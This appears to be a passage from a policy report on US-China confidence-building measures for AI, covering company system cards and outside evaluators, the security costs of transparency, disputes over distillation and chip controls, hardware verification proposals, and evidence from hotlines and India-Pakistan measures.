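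Chinese developers often publish the model itself, which is more useful than a system card. In April 2026 DeepSeek described its new V4 model as three to six months behind the best, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Foreign experts can check such a claim by downloading DeepSeek's models, but they can't download the leading American ones. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access further with an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. While that ban applied, a foreign ministry could read the models' system cards but could not lawfully use the models to check them.

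A change in what Chinese companies publish may also be weak evidence of what they are building. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has alternated between prioritizing control and prioritizing growth as its view of China's technology and economy has changed. If Chinese companies suddenly published less, a new policy could be the cause.

### What a foreign ministry can and cannot learn

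A foreign ministry can learn from a company's safety framework what would delay a release. If the company promises not to sell a model that could help amateurs make a virus until the model has strong safeguards, the ministry knows which test results to look for. The system card then shows which dangers the company tested for, how the model did and what the company has done to stop misuse. A health or interior ministry could use this information to prepare its own defences.

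Companies usually publish a system card when they release the model, so other governments get little advance warning from it. System cards also leave out most of what would worry a defence ministry.

The first gap in company disclosures is unreleased models, which a company may use internally for months before publishing anything about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in early 2026, but few outsiders get such access.

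Information about military versions is even harder to find. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and system cards describe the products companies sell to the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A reader in Beijing could learn about these contracts from a press release, but couldn't learn from it whether the Pentagon received a version with fewer safeguards.

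American readers of Chinese company reports have the same problem. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examine how China's armed forces draw on civilian AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies won more of the military's contracts for DeepSeek tools than state-owned companies. Because anyone can download and adapt DeepSeek's models, the company may not know about all these uses, and even an honest report from it could leave some out.

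### AlphaGo and the risk of alarm

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* examined how China's armed forces reacted, using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. The study used the synthetic control method, which combines comparison series into one that matches the real trend before an event, then estimates the event's effect from the gap between the two afterwards. Xiao found that military publications on AI rose significantly after the match, and called it a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

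Drawing on a study, Patell and Guest say that Chinese military analysts saw DeepMind as an extension of the American state. Yet DeepMind was based in London, and when Google bought it in 2014, the founders had reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. That assurance evidently did little to convince the analysts that the company was separate from the US government.

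The study is limited because publications measure attention, not spending or plans. The Pentagon was also openly promoting AI as a source of military advantage in those years, which could explain some of the increase. AlphaGo was a display of ability, while system cards are partly about safety, so the findings may not apply to them.

But a system card also describes a model's abilities, and a suspicious government has good reason to believe those claims more readily than the ones about safeguards. Customers can confirm that a model writes good software, but not that its safeguards would remain in a version for an intelligence agency. A rival government can therefore conclude from a system card that a model is dangerous without being convinced that it is under control.

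Anthropic's Mythos is a likely example. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026, and reports that it could find thousands of software flaws then led the White House to consider reviewing such models before release. Chinese officials had more reason to worry, because the flaws might be in their networks and an American company controlled the model. Anthropic could hardly have prevented these worries by keeping quiet, since software makers needed to know about the flaws to fix them.

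Releases by Chinese companies can alarm Western observers too. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* notes that some Western commentators also used the phrase "Sputnik moment" about DeepSeek's cheap models, which the company had published for anyone to use.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, AI companies began working much more closely with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like that of employees. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees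 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six moved into Anthropic's offices and were given desks and company equipment. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

METR published its first findings under the new terms on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and how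 much its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

An earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It was published without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but companies want to keep more of that evidence from competitors, including Chinese developers. Beijing is therefore likely to get the conclusions without the evidence.

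Some Americans don't trust the arrangement either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and that the two are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Chinese officials would probably also object that METR is an American organisation.

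An evaluator's public disagreement with a company is some evidence of its independence. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that METR is under Anthropic's influence. Suppose it also thinks an influenced evaluator would publish a finding like the one about the threshold 10% of the time, and an independent one 40% of the time. After reading the finding, Beijing should lower its estimate that METR is under Anthropic's influence from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

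Even if Beijing trusted METR completely, it would learn only part of what it wants to know. METR assesses the risks of a company's models and how much AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't investigate what the US government plans to do with the models. On technical questions, an evaluator from a country both sides trusted, or tests that others could repeat, might be more convincing.

### Anthropic's capability figures

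On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a lower score means better prediction. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

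A series of such figures could show a foreign government how fast a company's models were improving. System cards show this poorly because the tests keep changing. But the government could not check the figures without the same text and access to the model. Companies also divide text into different units, so American and Chinese figures might not be comparable. And if the figures showed a growing American lead, accurate numbers could alarm the Chinese government more than vague ones.

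### Whether to believe a company or a state

Company safety reports are in some ways more credible than government ones. A company that publishes a false report can face fines in California, lawsuits from investors and leaks from staff, whom the state's law protects if they report serious dangers. Customers and competitors also test its products every day. A defence ministry that exaggerates the safety of a secret system faces much less risk of being caught or penalised.

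But companies also have reasons to mislead. They may exaggerate a model's abilities to attract investors, or play down its dangers to avoid regulation. Even DeepSeek's claim to be months behind could have helped it, since a company that seems less threatening may face fewer export controls. And a company can't promise how its government will behave. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and American companies can sign contracts that they aren't allowed to discuss.

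A company's ties to its government also complicate how other governments interpret its disclosures. Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a Chinese system in which the state sets testing and safety standards and expects companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products. A statement from such a company may reveal something about official policy, but foreign governments will suspect that officials approved it. A more independent company is easier to believe, but its disclosures reveal less about its government's intentions.

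Governments could fill part of this gap themselves. In their AI dialogue, the United States and China could each tell the other whether its armed forces use versions of published models with fewer safeguards, and for what kinds of work. Neither could easily check the other's answer, but a government that gave a false one would be responsible for it and could no longer blame a company for leaving something out.

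## What transparency costs the state that offers it

If the United States told China how its armed forces use AI models, Chinese officials might worry less about some of those uses, but they would also learn where American forces depend on the technology. Information that shows a state is behaving well can also help a rival attack it or catch up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Confidence-building measures do not limit weapons, but a state that offers information still has to decide how much it can safely reveal.

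### Enough to reassure, little enough to be safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret, and a rival tries to detect whether it is doing so. The first state gets better terms from the rival if it agrees not to arm. For the deal to last, detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, but monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

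Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme costs 1.2 a year and has a 20% chance each year of producing a weapon. The weapon would be worth 40 more than having neither weapon nor deal, so cheating has an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 − 1.2, or 6.8. The deal is worth 10, and the state loses it if the weapon appears or if the rival detects the programme first. If the chance of detection is t, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8t), which offsets the gain when t is 0.6. If the weapon takes longer to build and the chance of success is only 10% each year, a t of 0.2 is enough to offset the gain.

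Transparency can be rated on a scale from 0, where the rival sees nothing, to 1, where it sees everything. If the rival needs at least 0.6 to be reassured and the host, the state offering access, can safely allow at most 0.4, no level meets both conditions. But the host may be able to shield sensitive details so that the same access reveals less. If this raises the safe limit to 0.7, any level from 0.6 to 0.7 meets both conditions.

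In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could learn about other military technology. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its radar and stealth technology. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

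Iraq could not find a level of inspection that would prove it had disarmed without endangering Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that had hidden them also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed the most intrusive inspections. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that inference contributed to the invasion of 2003.

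Confidence-building measures often need less transparency than arms control. A hotline can be useful with almost no transparency, while a measure meant to show that a data centre isn't training military models needs much more. Rivals may also be unwilling to make a deal at all, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that they must be open to one before they can usefully discuss how to protect their secrets. A government that would rather race can use the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse one.

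### Showing a lead or a lag

A state that reveals a lead may spur its rival to go faster. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this with two AI companies. One company finds a dangerous ability in its model and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. Advanced companies find such dangers more often, so a competitor that hears the warning may infer that the company is advanced and bring forward its own research, even though the warning doesn't describe the company's progress.

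Suppose that 60% of companies that find such a danger are advanced, and that the competitor gains from speeding up only if the sender is more than 50% likely to be advanced. The sender gains 4 from warning, because a warning makes an accident less likely, but loses anywhere from 0 to 20 in preparing it. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced sender loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2.

In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced company then warns only if preparation costs less than 2, which happens 10% of the time, and a less advanced company warns only if preparation costs less than 3, which happens 15% of the time. Half of the warnings therefore come from advanced companies, and the competitor gains nothing by speeding up more or less often.

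If a government subsidy raised the value of warning to 8, both kinds of company would warn twice as often, but the competitor would speed up after every warning, so it would speed up four times as often overall. An observer who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because half the warnings would still come from advanced companies.

Ding's main example is Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI expanded its programme of trusted access for cybersecurity soon afterwards, though Ding notes that public records can't show whether the warning affected OpenAI's release plans. There is better evidence from mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In the model, if a company's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt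 it too, its warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they speed up the race.

A state that reveals a lag invites pressure by showing its rival where it is vulnerable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An American official could take this as evidence that chip controls work. Beijing therefore has a reason to withhold figures on how much its companies depend on rented chips.

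Revealing weakness can also unsettle allies. Between the world wars, Britain had promised to protect France against a German attack, but its stocks of war material had run so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman write that Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how little the promise was worth.

### Theft, sabotage and deception

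Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about weaknesses in the hardware and which security systems protect it. This information could help someone steal the model weights. Visitors may also learn which power line or cooling plant the whole site depends on, which would help a saboteur.

Methods for testing dangerous abilities can leak too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, notes that each extra recipient adds to the risk. If ten institutes each had an independent 5% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). The paper also warns that companies may stop volunteering information if an institute shares it too widely. A government that shares too much with a rival could therefore learn less about its own companies.

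A rival can also use exchanges of information to deceive. The Soviet Union filed its biological declarations while running a secret weapons programme. Even an accurate figure can mislead. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its technical report that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the whole cost.

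Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, later called the figure misleading for another reason. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they argue that it left out the cost of data DeepSeek had obtained by copying American models. The agencies are not neutral, and some of their dates are inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September of that year.

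### The measures ranked

The table lists the measures from least to most revealing. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and a determined state could do better than they suggest. Scher and Thiergart think a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat checks on an AI agreement.

| Measure | What a rival learns | Difficulty of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of restraint | What the state says it intends | Low, unless outsiders could see a breach |
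| Emergency channel | The facts of one accident, if there is one | Low for a bare denial, high for records that help remove an intruder |
| Shared protocols | How the state says it tests models and handles incidents | Low, because it can agree to a procedure and ignore it |
| Company disclosures | What released models can do and how companies limit misuse | High for the abilities of a model on sale, low for hidden versions |
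| Notice of a training run | Its rough size and timing | Medium for a false size, low for leaving a run out |
| Declaration | The country's chips, large sites and projects | Medium for the number of chips, low for their purpose |
| Visit to a data centre | A site's hardware, layout and security | High for the number of chips, low for their use |
| Hosted test | What an unreleased model can do | High for a high score, low for a low one |

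A state that reveals more about itself can give a rival stronger evidence, but not always about what worries the rival. Hosting a test reveals a great deal, yet a low score proves little. An emergency message can be more useful relative to how much it reveals, because records that help remove an intruder show little beyond the accident itself.

### What rivals already know

A state gives up less by disclosing information its rival already has. In 1921 the British Admiralty expected to hear before long if another country started building a battleship, even without inspectors. Large data centres are now similarly hard to hide because satellites can observe them. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models are. Sharing the locations of the largest sites would reveal little,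 since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their size.

The history of computer security suggests that people overestimate the harm of openness. Companies long argued that disclosing how their technology worked would discourage innovation. The field has since become more open, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds no sign that openness has crippled the field. But an AI company can't take back a copied model the way a software company can repair a published flaw.

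Secrecy has risks too, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing tends to plan for the worst. Scher and colleagues argue that exchanging information would make states less likely to mistake rapid progress in AI for a sign of imminent aggression. In 1967, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe report that the officials also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

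Hidden progress can also undermine an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that see a rival's new abilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

The case for openness is stronger for data centres than for models. A state gives away little by listing its data centres, because rivals can find most of them anyway, but for the same reason the list does little to reassure those rivals. Rivals most want to know what unreleased models can do. Satellites can't show that, so a state that discloses it gives up a real advantage.

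### Distillation and chip controls in 2026

In 2026, disputes over technology made both the United States and China warier of openness. American officials mainly feared copying. The September advisory alleged that Chinese companies, probably with Beijing's knowledge, often copied American models through intermediaries that hid the companies' identities. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could weaken American chip controls because it lets Chinese developers draw on the abilities of rival American models.

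American companies responded by revealing less. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a change that makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. The agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers to users they suspect of distillation. Safety researchers also send models large numbers of systematic questions, so a company could mistake Chinese researchers for people trying to copy its model. The researchers might then unknowingly report results based on altered answers.

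China mainly feared pressure from the United States. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Washington is looking for ways to tighten chip controls, and if China gave honest figures on rented chips or delayed models, Washington could use them to decide where to tighten next. The United States could promise not to use the information this way, but China would have little reason to trust that promise.

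Despite these disputes, the two governments announced the AI incident channel less than three weeks after the advisory, perhaps partly because a channel reveals almost nothing until someone uses it. Wu reports that the two leaders also extended their trade truce, but only by two months. A data centre's floor plan could help an attacker for years, so neither side has much reason to hand one over during such a short truce.

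### Ways to reveal less

The simplest protection is to report only aggregate figures. If a state discloses a national total of one million chips, a rival can roughly estimate what the state could train but doesn't learn which buildings to attack. However, the total is harder to check than a list of sites, because analysts can't compare it with the power supply of any one building.

Delaying disclosure helps because secrets about AI lose their value quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a rival could match a model six months later with about a third of the compute, so learning how the developer did it would be worth less. But a late report is less useful as a warning, so delay suits records of past training runs better than news of a dangerous ability.

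A state can also limit who receives the information. Ding finds that adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a competitor speeds up after a public warning. A channel between governments offers less protection, because the rival government receives the message and could pass it to its companies.

An outside inspector could examine everything and report only whether a state had kept its word. Coe and Vaynman note that, in principle, this removes the trade-off between transparency and security. In practice, both sides must believe that the inspector is impartial and can keep spies out. A government might doubt this because the CIA used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

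*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could replace the inspector. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor, which would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. These processors would combine their records and sign a statement, for example that a training run used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, without giving the exact figure. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its signing key. The design would be public, so both governments could examine it.

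The device would have to withstand tampering by the state that owned the building, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Both sides would also have to trust the factories. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the problems with security features built into chips, a problem that would matter to China if the chips came from Nvidia. They suggest that separate devices examined by both sides could monitor data passing between existing chips. Either method would cover only the chips a state had agreed to monitor, so a rival would still need other evidence that there were no hidden chips.

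## Whether the measures reduce tension

A state that opens a hotline or declares its data centres takes some risk in the hope of calming its rival. Practitioners tend to think the risk is worth taking. Krepon, for example, credits confidence-building measures with an "essential role" in improving relations between East and West during the Cold War. But few researchers have tried to measure the effect, and most of the evidence comes from case histories.

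### What would count as success

A measure could reduce the number of incidents, such as collisions or network intrusions, make incidents less likely to grow into crises or fighting, or reduce suspicion. It may do one of these without the others. For example, safer rules at sea can prevent collisions between navies without reducing their distrust of each other. Each effect should be judged against what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe.

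Before-and-after comparisons are misleading because states tend to adopt measures when relations are already improving and drop them when relations worsen. Washington and Moscow signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during a thaw that may explain part of the later fall in incidents. The Vienna Document broke down along with relations between Russia and the West.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Fifty have improving relations and a 10% chance of a crisis each year, and fifty have worsening relations and a 30% chance. Forty of the improving pairs and ten of the worsening pairs open a hotline that has no effect. On average, 14% of the pairs with a hotline will have a crisis each year, compared with 26% of the others, so the hotline will seem to cut the risk of a crisis by nearly half.

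The error can also go the other way and make a very useful hotline seem to do almost nothing. If forty of the worsening pairs and ten of the improving ones open a hotline that halves each pair's risk of a crisis, the pairs with a hotline will have crises 13% of the time and the pairs without one 14% of the time.

Crises that never happen also leave few records. *Call Me Maybe*, a review of hotlines by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, notes that governments have never released a full list of hotline uses. In one reported success, Moscow is said to have used the hotline in December 1984 to warn Washington that a stray Soviet missile seemed to be heading for Hamburg. The missile crashed in Finland. The review found little evidence about the case, so it is hard to know whether the message mattered.

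### Statistical studies

The largest collection of data on these measures is the University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues. It lists 303 treaties and international organisations that linked 125 pairs of rivals between 1945 and 2006. It scores each from 1 to 5 for expected effectiveness, on the assumption that measures that require more of states should build more confidence. A single exchange of information scores 1, and joint defence planning scores 5. The scores don't record whether conflict fell afterwards.

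Expectation and reality can differ widely. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that they would not have chemical weapons, an entry the coders gave a 2. Five years later India admitted that it had a stockpile.

The dataset also leaves out informal measures, includes alliances such as NATO, and mostly omits the dates when states abandoned an agreement. Researchers would therefore have to recode much of it before using it to estimate the effect of hotlines or notices.

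The best statistical evidence is about ceasefires. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna, 2003) examined how long peace lasted after wars between states, using hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that fighting will resume at any given time. It found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, especially those with demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. The study controlled for how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how strong the two sides were.

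Selection probably doesn't explain this result. Fortna found in *Peace Time* that states usually put more effort into agreements where peace is hardest to keep, which should make agreements look less effective than they are. But most of these measures are much stronger than a hotline or a yearly declaration. The joint commissions are the closest match, since they give officers from both sides a regular place to deal with incidents.

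Researchers have also studied defence cooperation agreements, which commit two countries to activities such as joint exercises, arms sales and sharing secrets. Between 1980 and 2010, a general agreement of this kind was associated with about 70% lower odds that the two countries would threaten or use force against each other. The estimate is based on about 225,000 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. It compares each pair with itself over time, so lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, can't explain the result. But a new government that wanted better relations could have produced both the agreement and the peace.

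Other results from the same data are less encouraging. Agreements on a single subject, such as buying weapons, were associated with odds of conflict more than two and a half times as high, perhaps because countries with a difficult history choose more modest agreements. All the agreements together had no clear effect. Kinne, in *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, found that agreements led to more cooperation when the two countries had many partners in common. The United States and China have few close defence partners in common, so even the favourable results may not apply to them.

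Evidence on military transparency is mostly indirect. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke reported in 2021 that serious military disputes were less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites. This suggests that better information can discourage conflict. But satellites collect information without the rival's consent, so the finding is weak evidence of what a state achieves by volunteering information.

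Hotlines have had even less statistical study. Simon and Simon, who analysed messages between President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, note that most earlier work describes hotlines or recommends them. Founders Pledge classified the messages that Washington and Moscow exchanged during the 1967 war in the Middle East, and judged that 86% were attempts to manage the crisis and 5% were threats. These figures don't measure whether the attempts worked. In 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Soviet officials, neither side is known to have used the hotline.

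As more states acquired nuclear weapons, they opened more hotlines, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2024). That is weak evidence that hotlines work, because a government may open one for prestige or because it is cheap.

### Experiments on assurances

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly choose who receives a promise or a piece of information. For *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025), Takei asked 1,515 American adults in May 2024 to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half were also told that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

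Among people who read about China, learning of the broken commitment cut the share who would believe its future promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and could have been due to chance. A rival seems to lose more credibility than an ally when it breaks its word. But this difference disappeared when Takei asked about trust in the two countries' governments and citizens, support for the change in policy, and willingness to work with the government. Respondents remained willing to cooperate with China on shared concerns even if they doubted its promises.

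The experiment shows that breaking a promise can damage a state's credibility, but it does not show that making one calms a rival. Takei leaves open whether the prospect of this damage makes promises more believable. The respondents were members of the public, not officials with access to intelligence. The result is still mildly encouraging for a US-China incident channel, since the two governments could keep using it after one had broken a pledge on something else.

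Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance more directly in a laboratory game, where costly gestures helped less than theory predicts. War games could test hotlines in a similar way, by running the same crisis with dozens of teams and giving a random half of them a direct line to the other side. Founders Pledge knew of no game that had done this. War games about AI have mostly studied escalation. In one that the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also warned that machines may be worse than people at recognising a rival's attempt to calm things down. If so, an assurance might reach the other side's leaders but have no effect on the systems they had already activated.

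### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, mostly over Kashmir, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They have also maintained some confidence-building measures for more than thirty years, so their history shows what such measures do between governments that remain hostile.

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of them every 1 January. The treaty is binding, but it provides for no inspections and limits neither side's weapons. They first exchanged lists in 1992. Each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its list, yet the exchanges continued. The two governments exchanged lists in January 2002, when hundreds of thousands of their troops faced each other across the border, and again in January 2026, less than eight months after they bombed each other's air bases.

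The heads of military operations in the Indian and Pakistani armies also have a hotline, which their staffs have used weekly since the early 1990s. In 1986–87 a huge Indian exercise, Brasstacks, led Pakistan to move forces towards the border. The two countries agreed in 1991 to announce large exercises, and in 2005 they added ballistic missile tests.

| Measure | What it may have helped with | What happened anyway |
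|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking nuclear facilities, with yearly lists | No known deliberate attack on one | Indian strikes in 2025 on bases with likely nuclear roles |
| Weekly military hotline | A renewed ceasefire in 2021 and the end of fighting in 2025 | Fighting in 1999, 2019 and 2025 |
| Notice of large exercises | No repeat of the Brasstacks scare | The mobilisation of 2001–02 |
| Notice of ballistic missile tests | Less risk of mistaking a test for an attack | India's stray cruise missile of 2022 |

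The hotline's best result came in February 2021, when the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations used it to agree to observe the ceasefire strictly. India had counted more than 5,000 violations along the line dividing Kashmir in 2020. After the agreement, the shooting almost stopped for four years. But both governments had other reasons to want quiet. India, for example, was in a standoff with China on another border. The hotline gave them a quick way to reach and maintain a truce they already wanted.

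A hotline is less useful when one side prefers not to talk. After India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan prepared to retaliate, and neither side reportedly used the hotline between them. India acknowledged the accident two days later. The missile caused little damage, and Pakistan held back, but the case is worrying because hotlines are meant for explaining such accidents.

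In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and began air and missile strikes on 7 May. According to a report by the Toda Peace Institute, reassurance is based on the idea that conflict comes from miscalculation. Here both the attack and India's response were deliberate, so a better hotline would probably not have prevented the conflict.

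The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called the fighting between India and Pakistan "an unusually severe military crisis", according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). It judged that India had hit air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, but that both sides had taken steps to avoid escalation. The 1988 agreement covers places such as reactors and stores of nuclear material, so India could strike an air base without clearly breaking it.

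The agreement may have helped to keep India and Pakistan from targeting each other's nuclear facilities, but so could fear of retaliation and of radioactive fallout near their own cities. In August 2026 India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian weapon might have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear site by accident (The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026)). The weapon, a loitering munition that circles in search of a target, had failed to find a radar near the Sargodha air base. An Indian air marshal had denied in May 2025 that India had hit the site. Because the agreement's lists of nuclear facilities are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Kirana Hills was on one.

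On 10 May Pakistan's head of operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. The United States had also been pressing both governments, and India says its strikes persuaded Pakistan to call. According to Chauhan, India kept Sargodha as an approved target even after Pakistan made contact, because it wanted to strike last. A working hotline can therefore help two armies stop firing once their governments decide to.

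The measures have not slowed the arms competition either, though they were not designed to. SIPRI estimates that India's arsenal grew from 180 to 190 warheads in a year and that 12 may now be deployed, which would be a first for India, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026).

### Which conditions the US-China measures meet

The measures that lasted in South Asia and the yearly reviews between the American and Soviet navies share several features. Officials use them routinely, and people who know the subject deal with each other directly. Each measure has a narrow purpose, and both sides lose something if it fails. These features are drawn from a handful of cases, and some may result from a stable relationship as much as they cause one.

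| Condition | US-China AI measures, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Routine use | No public sign of regular messages or drills on the channel |
| Professional contacts | Not yet clear, since neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel |
| Narrow purpose | Partly, because the channel is only for incidents, but they have no public definition |
| Interest on both sides | Yes for accidents, less so for anything that affects the race |

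Lonergan notes that the US and Chinese governments share a worry about AI's part in decisions on nuclear weapons, and that China also sees AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule. But she also quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. Both governments can want to hear about an escaped model without wanting to reassure each other about how fast they are developing AI.

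The two governments could meet the missing conditions without revealing much. Technical staff could hold a weekly call, as in South Asia, and begin by discussing minor faults and exchanging test messages. By the time a serious accident happened, they would know each other and would not need a minister's permission to call.

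## Whether the measures lead to binding agreements or replace them

Weekly calls and test messages would make the US-China channel more useful, but they would not limit what either country builds. Some supporters of confidence-building measures hope they will lead to a treaty that sets such limits, while some critics fear that governments will offer the measures instead. The 1988 agreement on missile launches is binding but does not limit weapons, so the dispute is about whether the measures will lead to verified limits, not just to a binding treaty.

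### How a measure could help or hinder a treaty

A confidence-building measure could make binding limits easier to reach by helping officials learn how the other government works and whom to ask about a problem. Officers or engineers who have hosted foreign visitors a few times may find the next visit less alarming. A rule about announcing training runs has to define a training run, and treaty negotiators can reuse the definition. If a rival's notices prove accurate for years, its promise to respect a limit becomes more believable.

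But a measure could also replace binding limits. A president under pressure to act on AI can announce a hotline, claim success and move on, and the press and legislators may then lose interest. If another government later proposes a treaty, a state that opposes limits can reply that talks are already under way.

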